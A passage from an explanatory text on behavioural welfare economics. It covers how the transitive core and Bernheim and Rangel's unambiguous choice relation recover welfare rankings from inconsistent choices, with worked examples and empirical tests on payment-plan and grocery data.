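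Covering relations are still used in voting problems. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) applies them to votes on how to assign objects to people, and finds that the set of assignments that no other assignment covers can be exponentially large. A cautious relation can therefore leave a decision-maker with far too many options.

### Missing, frequent and tempted choices

The theorem requires a choice from every pair of options. Five options make ten pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Shopping records rarely come close to covering them all.

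If some pairs are missing, no rule satisfies all six axioms, because two of them, the principle of revealed preferences and prudence, conflict. Suppose an economist saw a person take x over y and y over z, but never saw her choose between x and z. These choices contain no cycle, so the principle of revealed preferences requires the rule to keep both comparisons. By transitivity, the rule must then rank x at least as high as z. But prudence forbids this, because her choices never revealed x ≽ z.

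An economist can still apply the core's definition to incomplete data, and Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok show that the result is always transitive. In this example, though, the core ranks nothing. Keeping x over y requires x ≽ z, because y ≽ z, and keeping y over z also requires x ≽ z, because x ≽ y. The missing comparison between x and z therefore removes both rankings, just as observing z chosen over x would. Nishimura regards the right method for incomplete data as an open question. Bouacida and Martin nevertheless apply the core to grocery purchases that do not cover every pair.

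The core also ignores how often a person makes each choice. Suppose she meets each pair from {x, y, z} twenty times, and always chooses x over y, y over z and x over z. The core then gives the full ranking x, y, z. If she chooses z over x just once, the economist has to record x and z as tied. The core then drops x over y and y over z, although she made the same choice from each of those pairs all twenty times. An economist could avoid this by recording the majority choice from each pair, but would then have to decide how large a majority shows a real preference.

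The core also doesn't depend on how strongly she prefers one option to another. A choice that reflects a slight preference can cancel one that reflects a strong preference. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) develops a method for measuring the intensity of preferences by least squares, the standard technique for fitting a line to data. With such measurements, an economist could tell which of the conflicting choices reflects the weaker preference.

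Systematic mistakes are a deeper problem. A smoker who wants to quit may still always choose a cigarette over gum, gum over nothing, and a cigarette over nothing. Her choices are transitive, so the core ranks the cigarette first. Nishimura acknowledges that economists who study temptation and habit don't accept the principle of revealed preferences, on which this result depends.

Systematic mistakes can also produce cycles that make the core's ranking wrong. In the 2014 draft, Nishimura notes that if a person overlooks some of the options on a menu, the core can rank y strictly above x when every utility function that fits her behaviour ranks x higher. The hotel traveller could be making a similar mistake. If the economist uses her choice from the full menu, the core ranks x above z, even if z is the hotel she would enjoy most.

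## What the transitive core recovers in particular models

Nishimura applied the transitive core to five models in which choices can form cycles, because the six axioms don't show how useful the core is. An economist who uses the core needs to know only the choices from every pair, not the formula that produced them.

The five results differ because of how the core treats ties. Adding options can only remove comparisons from the core, as the downward consistency axiom requires. A tie consists of two comparisons, x ≽ y and y ≽ x. If new options conflict with one of them, the core ranks the pair strictly, and if they conflict with both, it leaves the pair unranked.

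### Differences too small to notice

A coffee drinker may not taste the difference between 10 and 11 grams of sugar, or between 11 and 12, but may taste the difference between 10 and 12. R. Duncan Luce modelled this in 1956 with what he called a semiorder. Each option has a utility u, and the person notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold ε, the "just noticeable difference":

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) − ε.

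She is therefore indifferent between any two options whose utilities differ by ε or less.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and two options have utilities 2 and 1.5. She can't tell them apart, so an economist records a tie. Suppose a third option has utility 2.8. She prefers it to the option at 1.5 but can't tell it from the option at 2. Her choices form a cycle, since 2.8 beats 1.5, which ties with 2, which ties with 2.8. The third option conflicts with the comparison "1.5 is at least as good as 2", because 2 ties with 2.8 but 1.5 loses to it. No option could conflict with "2 is at least as good as 1.5", so the core ranks 2 strictly above 1.5, as the hidden utilities do.

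Nishimura proves that the core reproduces the whole utility order if utilities vary continuously and span more than twice the threshold. The span matters because the chooser cannot tell options in the middle of a narrow range from any other option, so the core leaves those middle options tied with one another. With a threshold of 1 and utilities from 0 to 1.5, this happens to all options between 0.5 and 1.

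Continuity matters because a third option can separate two others only if its utility falls in the right range. To separate options with utilities of 2 and 1.5, its utility must be above 2.5 and no higher than 3, or at least 0.5 and below 1. An option at 4 would beat both and so wouldn't separate them. In a shop with only a few products, the core may therefore leave ties that a fuller selection would break.

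### Rewards at different dates

In the standard model of choice over time, a person multiplies the utility of a reward by a discount factor δ(t) that depends only on when it arrives. Each dated reward then has a single value, so her choices can't cycle. Efe Ok and Yusufcan Masatlioglu proposed a more general model in 2007, called relative discounting, in which the factor depends on both of the dates she is comparing. She ranks x dollars at date t at least as high as y dollars at date s if and only if

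u(x) ≥ η(s, t) u(y).

They proved that such preferences are transitive only when they reduce to the standard model.

Nishimura gives the example of a person who discounts normally up to some delay and treats all longer delays as equal to it. Suppose she values money at face value, discounts it by 20 per cent for a one-year wait, and treats any longer wait as one year. She chooses $100 now over $122 in a year, which is worth $97.60 to her. She chooses $122 in a year over $150 in two years, because the extra year reduces $150 to $120. But she chooses $150 in two years over $100 now, because the two-year wait also reduces $150 only to $120.

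According to Nishimura's theorem, the core ranks one dated reward at least as high as another if and only if the first is worth at least as much as the second when valued from every possible date. Valued as of today, $150 in two years is worth $120, which is more than $100 now. Valued as of a year from now, the $150 is still worth $120, but the $100 is worth $125 because it comes a year before that date. The ranking changes with the valuation date, so the core leaves the two rewards unranked.

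Her valuations at every date favour the later reward only if it is at least $156.25. They favour the $100 at every date only if the later reward is at most $100, because from year three onwards both rewards are at least a year old and she marks them up equally. The core therefore doesn't rank the $100 against any amount in between. An economist who thought that only today's valuation matters for her welfare could rank all of these rewards, but the core's definition doesn't favour today over any other date.

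### Unknown probabilities

Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper introduced justifiable preferences in 2011 for choices whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The person, or committee, has a utility function u and a set P of beliefs about the probabilities. They accept f over g if at least one belief supports it:

f ≽ g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g for some p in P.

Suppose a committee's members share the same tastes, but their estimates of the chance of rain range from 40 to 60 per cent. Bet A pays $100 if it rains, bet B pays $90 if it rains, and option C pays $50 for certain. If utility equals dollars, every member prefers A to B. But A is worth between $40 and $60, and B between $36 and $54, so some members would take C over either bet and others would not. If the committee treats such disagreement as a tie, it prefers A to B but ranks both equal to C, which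 is a cycle.

With only these three options, the core would rank A above C above B, just as it does for a semiorder. If a sure $49 is added, the committee prefers C, the $50 option, to $49, but $49 ties with A because the most pessimistic members value A at only $40. This conflicts with ranking A at least as high as C. Bet B already conflicts with ranking C at least as high as A, so the core now leaves A and C unranked.

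When every possible bet is available, the core ranks f at least as high as g if and only if every belief in P supports that ranking. Truman Bewley had proposed this unanimous relation as a model of choice. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) models a person whose judgements about her own well-being follow the unanimous relation and whose choices follow the justifiable one. Applied to her choices, the core recovers exactly the judgements that matter for welfare.

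Justifiable preferences are complete but can be nontransitive, while unanimous ones are transitive but can be incomplete. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) finds a similar symmetry in a broader family of preferences, where requiring only completeness leads to one type and requiring only a weak form of transitivity leads to its mirror image.

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove a similar result for a person who has several complete rankings and accepts a comparison if at least one of them supports it. The core is again the part on which all her rankings agree if the options include every mixture of one another, her rankings are continuous, and mixing an option with a better one always improves it. In addition, unless an option is best in all her rankings, some other option must beat it in all of them. Without these conditions the result can fail. Suppose there are only three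 options, and she has two rankings, which from best to worst are x, y, z and y, x, z. An observer sees x tied with y, and both above z. This relation is already transitive, so the core keeps the tie, although her two rankings disagree about x and y.

### Regret

In the theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, a person who chooses between two risky prospects considers how much she would regret or enjoy her choice in each possible state of the world. If state i has probability pᵢ, then

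x ≽ y if and only if the sum over all states of pᵢ Q(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)) is at least 0.

The function Q gives large differences more than proportional weight and makes regret the exact opposite of enjoyment, so Q(−a) = −Q(a). If Q were linear, she would maximise expected utility.

Nishimura uses three equally likely states and three prospects with these utilities:

| State | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
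| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Let Q square each difference and keep its sign. When she compares x with y, x is ahead by 2 in the first state and behind by 1 in each of the other two. The total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so she prefers x. She prefers y to z and z to x by the same calculation. Her choices cycle even though all three prospects have the same expected utility. Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal proved in 2011 that regret preferences are transitive only when they reduce to expected utility.

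Nishimura shows that the core respects statewise dominance. If x pays at least as much as y in every state, the core ranks x at least as high, and it ranks x strictly higher if x also pays more in some state. The core ranks some other pairs too, but he leaves open exactly which ones.

This is little help to an adviser, who could have assumed that more money in every state is better without observing any choices. Peter Fishburn developed a related model that is easier to analyse, in which the value of a prize also depends on the prize the person compares it with. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok work out a stricter version of the core for this model. This version ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if the first lottery's expected value is at least as high whichever prize serves as the point of comparison.

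### Majority voting

Nishimura's last application is to majority voting, where a society ranks policy x at least as high as policy y if at least as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x. The same rule describes a person who chooses whichever option is better on more attributes. The core gives a welfare ranking for the society or the person.

Suppose three voters rank four policies, from best to worst, as xyzw, wxyz and zwxy. Majorities prefer x to z, z to w and w to x, which is a cycle. The transitive core ranks only one pair, placing x above y, and this is the only pair on which all three voters agree.

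Nishimura checks the core against four standards from voting theory and finds that it meets three:

- Pareto criterion: if every voter prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- Condorcet principle: a policy that beats every other policy in pairwise votes ranks above all of them.
- Smith's principle: if every policy in one group beats every policy outside it, those in the group rank above those outside.

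It fails the exclusive Condorcet principle, which requires society to choose a policy that no other policy beats, if there is one. Nishimura argues that this can be an advantage. In the simplest version of his example, 102 voters rank three policies:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50 | compromise, status quo, divisive policy |
| 51 | divisive policy, compromise, status quo |
| 1 | status quo, divisive policy, compromise |

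The divisive policy beats the compromise by 52 votes to 50 and ties with the status quo. It is the only unbeaten policy, so the exclusive Condorcet principle selects it, although 50 voters rank it last and all but one of the voters overall rank the compromise first or second. The core leaves the divisive policy and the compromise unranked because the compromise beats the status quo, which ties with the divisive policy, so society can still choose the compromise.

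But the core does badly on the other two pairs. It doesn't rank the compromise above the status quo, although 101 of the 102 voters do, because the status quo ties with the divisive policy, which beats the compromise. It ranks only one pair, placing the divisive policy above the status quo, although the voters split evenly between them. The core ignores the size of a majority, so a majority of 100 votes counts the same as a majority of two.

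### Which mistakes the core can undo

The semiorder is the only one of the five models for which Nishimura shows that the core recovers a complete ranking. The core can do this because weak perception may hide a preference but never reverses it. Whenever u(x) is at least u(y), the agent's choices reveal x ≽ y, so the data contain every true comparison. When u(x) exceeds u(y) by too little for the agent to notice, the choices also reveal y ≽ x, and the core only has to discard these false comparisons.

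The transitive core may not recover a ranking that underlies a person's choices. An economist might think that expected utility measures her true welfare and that regret distorts her choices. In the regret example, suppose we raise the utility of y by 0.1 in every state, so that its expected utility is 1.1 and that of x is still 1. She still chooses x over y, because 1.9² − 1.1² − 1.1² is positive. Under the prudence axiom, the core can't rank y above x unless she has revealed that preference, whatever she chooses from other pairs. So it can't recover the expected-utility ranking, even though the regret model contains it just as the semiorder contains u.

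Relative discounting and justifiable preferences contain several rankings, one for each date or belief, and the core keeps only the comparisons on which they all agree. The core would rank most pairs of bets if the committee's estimates of the chance of rain ran from 49 to 51 per cent, but if they ran from 0 to 100 per cent, it would rank one bet above another only if the first did at least as well as the second in both rain and dry weather.

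These models may make the core look less useful than it is in practice, because most of them can produce cycles throughout the set of options. Bouacida and Martin applied the core to an experiment in which 102 students chose between payment plans. About half the students made cyclic choices, but even for them the core narrowed each menu to 1.38 plans on average. An adviser who needs a ranking of every pair would still have to rank the pairs that the core leaves unranked. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) studies how to find the complete relation closest to a given one.

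### Adding the independence axiom

Choices between lotteries can look inconsistent without forming a cycle. Suppose someone takes a certain $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but takes a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Many economists think this shouldn't change her choice because of the independence axiom, which requires that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

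The transitive core doesn't detect this kind of inconsistency, so Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok propose a stricter version, the rational core. It is the largest part of a person's revealed preferences that satisfies the independence axiom and never conflicts with her other choices in the way the transitive core rules out. They prove that an economist can find it by taking the transitive core and then keeping only the comparisons that survive every such mixing. Under mild technical conditions, the rational core drops both of her choices in the example.

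The order of the two steps matters. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok describe a person who has a best guess about the probabilities of several states but will consider any other probabilities, more reluctantly the further they are from her guess. She takes x over y if, for some set of probabilities, the expected gain outweighs her reluctance to use it. In the right order, the two steps rank one option above another only if it pays at least as much in every state. In the reverse order, they rank every pair of options by expected payoff under her best guess.

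In a well-known experimental result called preference reversal, people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that the rational core never contains such a reversal if the person's preferences are continuous and respect larger payoffs, and they take this as support for their interpretation. It is weaker support than it seems, because any continuous, transitive relation that puts the largest sure prize on top has the same property. If gamble p ranks above gamble q, any sum at least as good as p is also at least as good as q, so the lowest sum at least as good as q can't be higher than the lowest sum at least as good as p.

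Whether the rational core is a better guide to welfare than the transitive core depends on whether violations of independence are mistakes. Someone may take the certain $3,000 because she would hate to gamble and end up with nothing, and she may stand by both choices on reflection. The rational core would then leave out preferences that she endorses.

### Easy choices and hard ones

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok interpret the core as the comparisons a person is sure of, while Nishimura interprets it as the economist's best guess at a complete ranking. Nishimura and Ok's preference structures show that the two can differ. A preference structure pairs the comparisons a person finds easy with her observed choices, which must agree with every easy comparison, including the strict ones. If she chooses x over y and easily ranks y above z, she must choose x over z. The same holds for Cerreia-Vioglio and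 Ok's sure comparisons.

For the semiorder with a threshold of 1, Nishimura and Ok count a comparison as easy only if the utilities differ by more than 1. The core ranks 2 above 1.5, but this comparison isn't easy, because the agent can't tell the two options apart. Under Nishimura's interpretation, the ranking is a fact about her welfare that she could not have discovered herself.

Nishimura and Ok also explain how such a person chooses from larger menus. She first removes every option that another one easily beats. She then picks from the smallest group of remaining options whose members each beat every remaining option outside it. If x, y and z form a strict cycle and she finds none of the comparisons easy, the group contains all three, so the theory allows her to choose any of them.

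An economist can't observe which comparisons a person finds easy, and several preference structures may explain the same choices. Nishimura and Ok therefore characterise the largest structure that fits, in which the person is as decisive as her choices allow. The theory places no restriction on choices from pairs, because any complete relation forms a preference structure when combined with an easy relation that compares no two different options.

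Another model describes a person who settles hard choices by asking for advice. Suppose a diner ranks the soup above the salad but can't compare either with the fish. For those comparisons she follows a waiter who thinks all three are equally good, so an economist records that the soup beats the salad and that both tie with the fish. From these choices the core ranks the soup above the fish and the fish above the salad, although neither the diner nor the waiter holds either view. This happens because Nishimura assumes that her choices come from a complete ranking, and this diner doesn't have one.

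## Ranking only what is never contradicted by choice

The diner who follows a waiter's advice is a problem for any method that assumes a complete ranking behind a person's choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid this assumption by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when she could have had the first. An economist can apply this definition to someone who maximises utility, follows a rule of thumb or copies what other diners order.

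The method needs a reason to respect people's choices that doesn't depend on those choices revealing preferences. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) gives two reasons, both of which he finds in a 1949 article by the economist Ian Little. The first is that choice may be a good proxy for well-being. If someone always takes A over B, and nobody can get her to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, she is probably better off with A. The second is that it may be good in itself for people to get what they would choose. An economist who relies only on the second reason can say that a policy gives people what they would choose, but not that it makes them happier.

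### Menus and frames

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation by its menu and by the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the order of the options, the default, or a number she has just heard. They call these "ancillary conditions", while other economists call them frames. A frame may affect what she chooses, but a planner should ignore it when judging her welfare.

It can be hard to tell a frame from a feature of an option. If every detail of the occasion counted as part of the option, no option would ever appear on two menus, and past choices would be no guide to anything. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what changes when a planner chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when the planner chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. The person no longer makes the decision, so the moment at which she would have made it belongs to the frame. By the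 same test, Bernheim treats hunger at the time of choosing as part of the frame, but hunger at the time of eating as part of the option.

The economist may also exclude situations that are a bad guide to welfare, a step that causes much of the controversy about the method. Let C(X, d) be the options the person is willing to choose from menu X in frame d. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if and only if

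y is not in C(X, d) for any remaining situation (X, d) whose menu contains both x and y.

If she never chose x or y when both were available, this condition ranks each above the other. For incomplete data, Bouacida and Martin therefore rank x above y only if she also chose x at least once when y was available.

### Why the relation has no cycles

This ranking can't contain cycles. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. From {x, y, z}, she couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. But she has to choose something. The same argument rules out longer cycles. It requires the economist to know her choices from all finite menus, because the contradiction appears on the menu that contains the whole cycle.

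Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with the four-choice example, in which a person takes x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z} and x from all three. She never takes y when x is available, or z when y is available, so x ranks above y and y above z. But she takes z from {x, z} and x from the full menu, so x and z stay unranked and the relation is not transitive. If the economist saw only the three pairs, no choice would contradict ranking z above x, and the relation would contain a cycle.

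A ranking without cycles is enough for giving advice, because every finite menu then has at least one option that no other option on it beats. On the full menu, only x is unbeaten, since x beats y and y beats z. On {x, z}, both options are unbeaten.

But the adviser has learned little from this. If the chooser had taken y from the full menu, y would have been the only unbeaten option there. As long as a choice counts as evidence, the relation never ranks anything on the menu above the option she took. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, of all the relations with this property, theirs ranks the most pairs. If another relation ranks x above y and theirs does not, she must at some point have taken y when x was available, and the other relation contradicts that choice.

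The transitive core, which drops a comparison if comparisons with any third option conflict with it, gives the opposite result in this example. If the economist records x and z as tied, the core ranks x above z and leaves y unranked. It therefore contradicts her choice of z from {x, z}. Bernheim and Rangel's relation does not contradict that choice, but it keeps two comparisons that form a cycle with it.

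An option can also be unbeaten on a menu even if a person never chooses it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes no jam at all when there are thirty. On the large menu, taking nothing is unbeaten because she chose it. Strawberry is unbeaten too, because she chose it over each alternative when the decision was easier.

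### Ranges instead of single figures

Suppose a person has a consistent ranking in each frame, and any menu can appear in any frame. Then x ranks above y in welfare exactly when she prefers x to y in every frame. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives the example of someone who will accept between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. He concludes only that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

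The same reasoning gives a range for consumer surplus, the difference between what goods are worth to a buyer and what she pays for them. Suppose a shopper's demand for coffee depends on an anchor, a number she happens to hear before shopping. With a typical anchor, she buys 10 − p kilos a year at p dollars a kilo. Other anchors raise or lower what she would pay for any quantity by up to 20 per cent. Her income doesn't affect how much coffee she buys.

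The price now rises from $4 to $6 and, with the typical anchor, she cuts her purchases from 6 kilos to 4. She pays $2 more for each of the 4 kilos, or $8. She also loses $2 on the 2 kilos she gives up, which were worth $10 to her and would have cost $8. The standard calculation gives $10 as the right compensation. But those 2 kilos were worth only $8 to her with the lowest anchor and $12 with the highest, so the full loss is between $8 and $12. If she received more than $12, she would choose the new situation over the old one whatever the anchor. If she received less than $8, she would always choose the old one. Between these amounts, her choice depends on the anchor.

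Bernheim and Rangel prove that such ranges shrink to the standard figure as the influence of frames disappears. By this criterion, an economist who ignores small inconsistencies will therefore be only slightly wrong.

The method is much less useful for judging a change in the frame itself. Suppose a new default leads someone to choose y from the same menu where she used to choose x. She has then chosen each when the other was available, so the method doesn't rank them. Her choices can't show whether the new default made her better or worse off unless the economist excludes one of those choices.

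Bernheim and Rangel also extend a classic theorem about markets. If firms maximise profits and all choices count, any competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative is unambiguously better for everybody. This holds for almost any consumer behaviour, however erratic. But it is weaker support for markets than it may seem, because counting every choice as evidence of welfare leaves no way to identify choices that harm the people who make them.

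### Present-biased choosers

A present-biased person gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the usual model, she discounts each period of delay by a factor δ and multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a further factor β, which is less than 1.

Suppose a person multiplies the utility of any future reward by 0.8 (β = 0.8, δ = 1). On Monday she can choose a reward worth 7 units of utility that day, 8.1 on Tuesday, or 10 on Wednesday. If she can commit herself on Monday, the three are worth 7, 6.48 and 8 to her, so she chooses Wednesday's. If she can't, she foresees that on Tuesday she will take the 8.1, because Wednesday's reward will then be worth only 8 to her. On Monday, the 8.1 is worth only 6.48, so she takes the 7 instead. She chooses Wednesday's reward in one case and Monday's in the other, from the same menu, so the criterion doesn't rank one above the other.

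Bernheim and Rangel prove a general rule for someone who foresees her own behaviour in this way. One plan ranks above another if and only if it is worth more even when its rewards are multiplied by β once for each period of delay and the other plan's later rewards are multiplied by β only once. Wednesday's reward therefore ranks above the 7 only if it is worth more than 7/0.64, or about 10.9, and below the 7 only if it is worth less than 7/0.8, or 8.75.

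This gap grows quickly with the delay. Even if β is 0.95, a reward 30 days away ranks above an immediate one only if it is about 4.7 times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when periods are as short as a day, their criterion may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

Counting only choices in which the person commits to a whole plan at once can narrow the gap. Wednesday's 10 then ranks above Monday's 7, because she always chooses it when she can commit. More generally, the best plan within an ordinary lifetime budget is the one she would commit to at the start. Many economists favour this result, but it depends on excluding her step-by-step choices. One could instead exclude the choices people make in advance, arguing that they appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone can't settle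 which choices to exclude.

### The cost of one contrary choice

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the relation typically ranks few pairs, and ranks even fewer as data accumulate. If someone chooses tea over coffee on 999 mornings and coffee over tea on one, the relation leaves the two unranked. More data normally help an economist, but here each new choice from the same pair can only remove a ranking. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, makes a similar point about a person whose choice of snack changes with the context. A rule that uses only the choices that stay the same across contexts can't show which snack is better for her.

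Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi offer an alternative that treats choice as random. They use axioms to derive a ranking from how often a person chooses each option from each menu. Bouacida and Martin point out that these frequencies resolve conflicts the unambiguous relation leaves open, so the result ranks every pair. This seems sensible for the tea drinker.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following the majority of choices. First, choices can be counted in many ways, since an economist can add situations that favor one option by varying the frame slightly. Second, people may choose best in a rare frame. If someone understands an insurance policy only when an adviser draws a diagram, the one choice she makes with the diagram may be a better guide to her welfare than twenty made without it.

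They respond to the objection by accepting that some pairs will stay unranked. This is reasonable when the range is $3 to $5, but less helpful when a government has to pick a default for a pension scheme and both options are unbeaten.

### Which choices to exclude

Excluding choices can only add rankings to the relation, so an economist who wants a more decisive answer will look for choices to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding those in which the person misperceived the menu. Suppose someone chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If he couldn't read the writing because the room was dark or he is blind, an adviser should follow the choice of x. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain look left and step into traffic from the right, their choice doesn't reveal their preferences, because they didn't see the danger. In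 both cases the person is wrong about what the options are, rather than about which is best.

Critics reply that this reintroduces the theory of mistakes that the method was supposed to avoid. In a phrase Ferreira takes from Manzini and Mariotti, the economist now needs a "way to disrespect choice". *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) argues that a policymaker who faces inconsistent choices does better to start with an explicit model of how people choose.

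Bernheim answers in his 2016 article that an economist can show a choice to be mistaken with much less than a full model. He imagines Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in the yellow one, but it contains pears and the red one contains apples. An economist who knows what is in the boxes, and what she believes is in them, can disregard her choice without knowing how she weighs one fruit against another. Her remaining choices don't have to agree with each other either, so the economist doesn't have to explain away every conflict as an error.

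This answer works for Norma but not for the present-biased chooser, who knows on Tuesday exactly what she is giving up by not waiting until Wednesday. Evidence about her beliefs can't justify excluding that choice, so an economist would need a view about self-control to exclude it.

Bernheim and Rangel find problems with some other ways to decide which choices count. One is to ask the person which of her conflicting choices she would rather follow. Her answer is another choice, made in its own frame, so counting it can only leave more pairs unranked unless the economist gives it special authority. Another is to count only choices between two options. The argument against cycles needs choices from larger menus, and without them the four-choice example becomes a cycle again.

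### When every choice shares an error

Rubinstein and Salant also show that the relation can be wrong about a pair that a person always ranks the same way. For example, someone ranks four options from best to worst as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Because b is above a both times, b is unambiguously better than a.

Now suppose that whenever he mistakenly reverses two options, he also reverses everything between them in his true ranking. His true ranking could then be c, a, b, d, with the middle two swapped on the first occasion and the whole list reversed on the second. It could also be d, a, b, c, with the whole list reversed on the first occasion and the middle two swapped on the second. No other ranking fits. For example, suppose b were truly above a. Then d could not be above both, because on the first occasion he would have reversed d and a without completely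 reversing d, b and a. It could not be below both for a similar reason, and the same goes for c. So c and d would both have to lie between b and a, but neither ranking with that pattern produces both reports. On this theory of his mistakes, a is better than b, although he reported the opposite every time.

In his 2008 lecture, Bernheim gives a general reply to arguments from models, which is that several models can fit the same choices perfectly yet imply different things about welfare. A present-biased person may be irrationally drawn to immediate rewards, in which case her welfare depends on the long-run discount factor δ alone. Or she may be irrationally anxious about the future, in which case the heavier discounting is correct and her patience about distant rewards is the mistake. Or a patient and an impatient part of her may be bargaining. All three models predict the same choices, so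 one model's success in predicting them is no reason to prefer its account of her welfare.

The hotel traveller raises the same difficulty. She first rules out some hotels by star rating and price, then applies a second rule to the rest. Bernheim discusses a similar two-step model by Manzini and Mariotti, in which only the second step counts as preference. An economist could equally call the first step preference, and none of her choices would show which description is right.

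This reply weakens the case for trusting any particular model, but Rubinstein and Salant's example works as long as their model could be true. Bernheim admits that such counterexamples exist and maintains only that consistent choice creates a strong presumption about welfare. The presumption is stronger when the frames are more varied. If someone chooses the same snack in a quiet room, when hungry and after reading the label, few single errors could explain all three choices. If every recorded choice was made in front of the same advertisement, their agreement is much weaker evidence about welfare.

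### Testing the relation and the core on data

How much the two cautious rules leave unranked in practice is an empirical question. Bouacida and Martin tested both on two sets of data.

The first came from an earlier experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 Italian students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. The payments could rise, fall, stay constant or jump sharply at the end. Four plans had two instalments and four had three. Each student chose from every possible menu within each set of four, making 22 choices. Bouacida and Martin analysed the 54 students whose choices contained cycles.

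The second data set was a scanner record of food purchases by 1,193 Americans who lived alone, from 2004 to 2013. Bouacida and Martin combined each month's purchases into a bundle of six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food. This produced 120 bundles per person, and so 7,140 pairs to rank. They defined each month's menu as all the bundles the person bought during the ten years and could have afforded that month. Every person's purchases contained cycles.

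To measure predictive power, they used an index that the economist Reinhard Selten devised. It is the share of choices that a rule predicts correctly, minus the average share of the menu that the rule allows. A rule that allows every option is always correct but scores 0. A rule that always narrows a menu of four to the one option chosen scores 0.75.

| | Plans: unambiguous choice | Plans: transitive core | Food: unambiguous choice | Food: transitive core |
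|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked | 80% | 76% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Unbeaten options per menu | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Selten's index | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest possible index | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Index for random choices | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Correct on a menu left out | 91% | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| Index on a menu left out | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Both rules usually left only one or two options. The unambiguous relation always ranked at least as many pairs as the core, because Bouacida and Martin recorded contradictory choices as conflicts rather than ties. In the four-choice example, their version of the core would rank nothing. But the shopping data did not include every menu, and the unambiguous relation contained cycles for 19 per cent of the shoppers, while the core contained none for any shopper.

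The number of cycles in a person's food purchases was a poor predictor of how well the rules would do, explaining 4 per cent of the variation in the index for the unambiguous relation and 8 per cent for the core. The number of direct contradictions, in which a person chose each of two options over the other, was a much better predictor. For the core, the share of short cycles that were direct contradictions also mattered, because cycles of three options remove further comparisons.

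The quality of the unranked options also mattered. Suppose the true order of four options is w, x, y, z. If a rule can't rank w and x, it leaves both as possible best options on all four menus that contain them. If it can't rank x and y, it leaves both only on the two menus that contain them but not w. In the experiment, such factors together explained 99 per cent of the variation for the unambiguous relation and 90 per cent for the core. In the food data, they explained 65 per cent for the unambiguous relation and 85 per cent for the core.

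Bouacida and Martin conclude that economists can give precise welfare guidance from data like these with few assumptions. The evidence is fairly good for the payment plans. The rules scored at least twice as high for the students as for simulated people who chose at random, and they predicted most choices from menus that the researchers had left out.

The food results are much weaker evidence. The main index can't detect a wrong prediction, because both rules always allow the option the person took. Random shoppers scored almost as high as real ones, probably because spending varies from month to month. A bundle from a high-spending month is revealed preferred to most bundles from low-spending months, whatever it contains, so even random purchases produce a nearly complete relation. On menus left out of the data, the unambiguous relation excluded the bundle the person bought almost a third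 of the time.

Even perfect predictions would not show that the rules measure welfare. Bouacida and Martin test how precise the rules' guidance is but leave open whether it is good. They expect less precision where sellers or experimenters manipulate the frame. A constant influence, though, can make the guidance more precise. For example, if a smoker wants to quit but always takes a cigarette, both rules rank the cigarette first.

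## Using a model of how mistakes are made

An economist who thinks something distorts the smoker's choices can start with a theory of how her preferences and her mistakes together produce her choices. The economist then works out which preferences could have led to the choices she made. If one option ranks above another in all of those preferences, the economist concludes that it is better for her, even if she never chose it.

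This can settle comparisons that the cautious rules leave open, but the answer is only as good as the theory.

### Shortlists and limited attention

Economists have studied three such theories closely, each of which splits a choice into two steps.

In the first, which Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2007, a person makes a shortlist. She removes every option that another option on the menu beats on one criterion, then picks from the rest by a second. The hotel traveller chooses this way. Neither criterion has to be complete or transitive.

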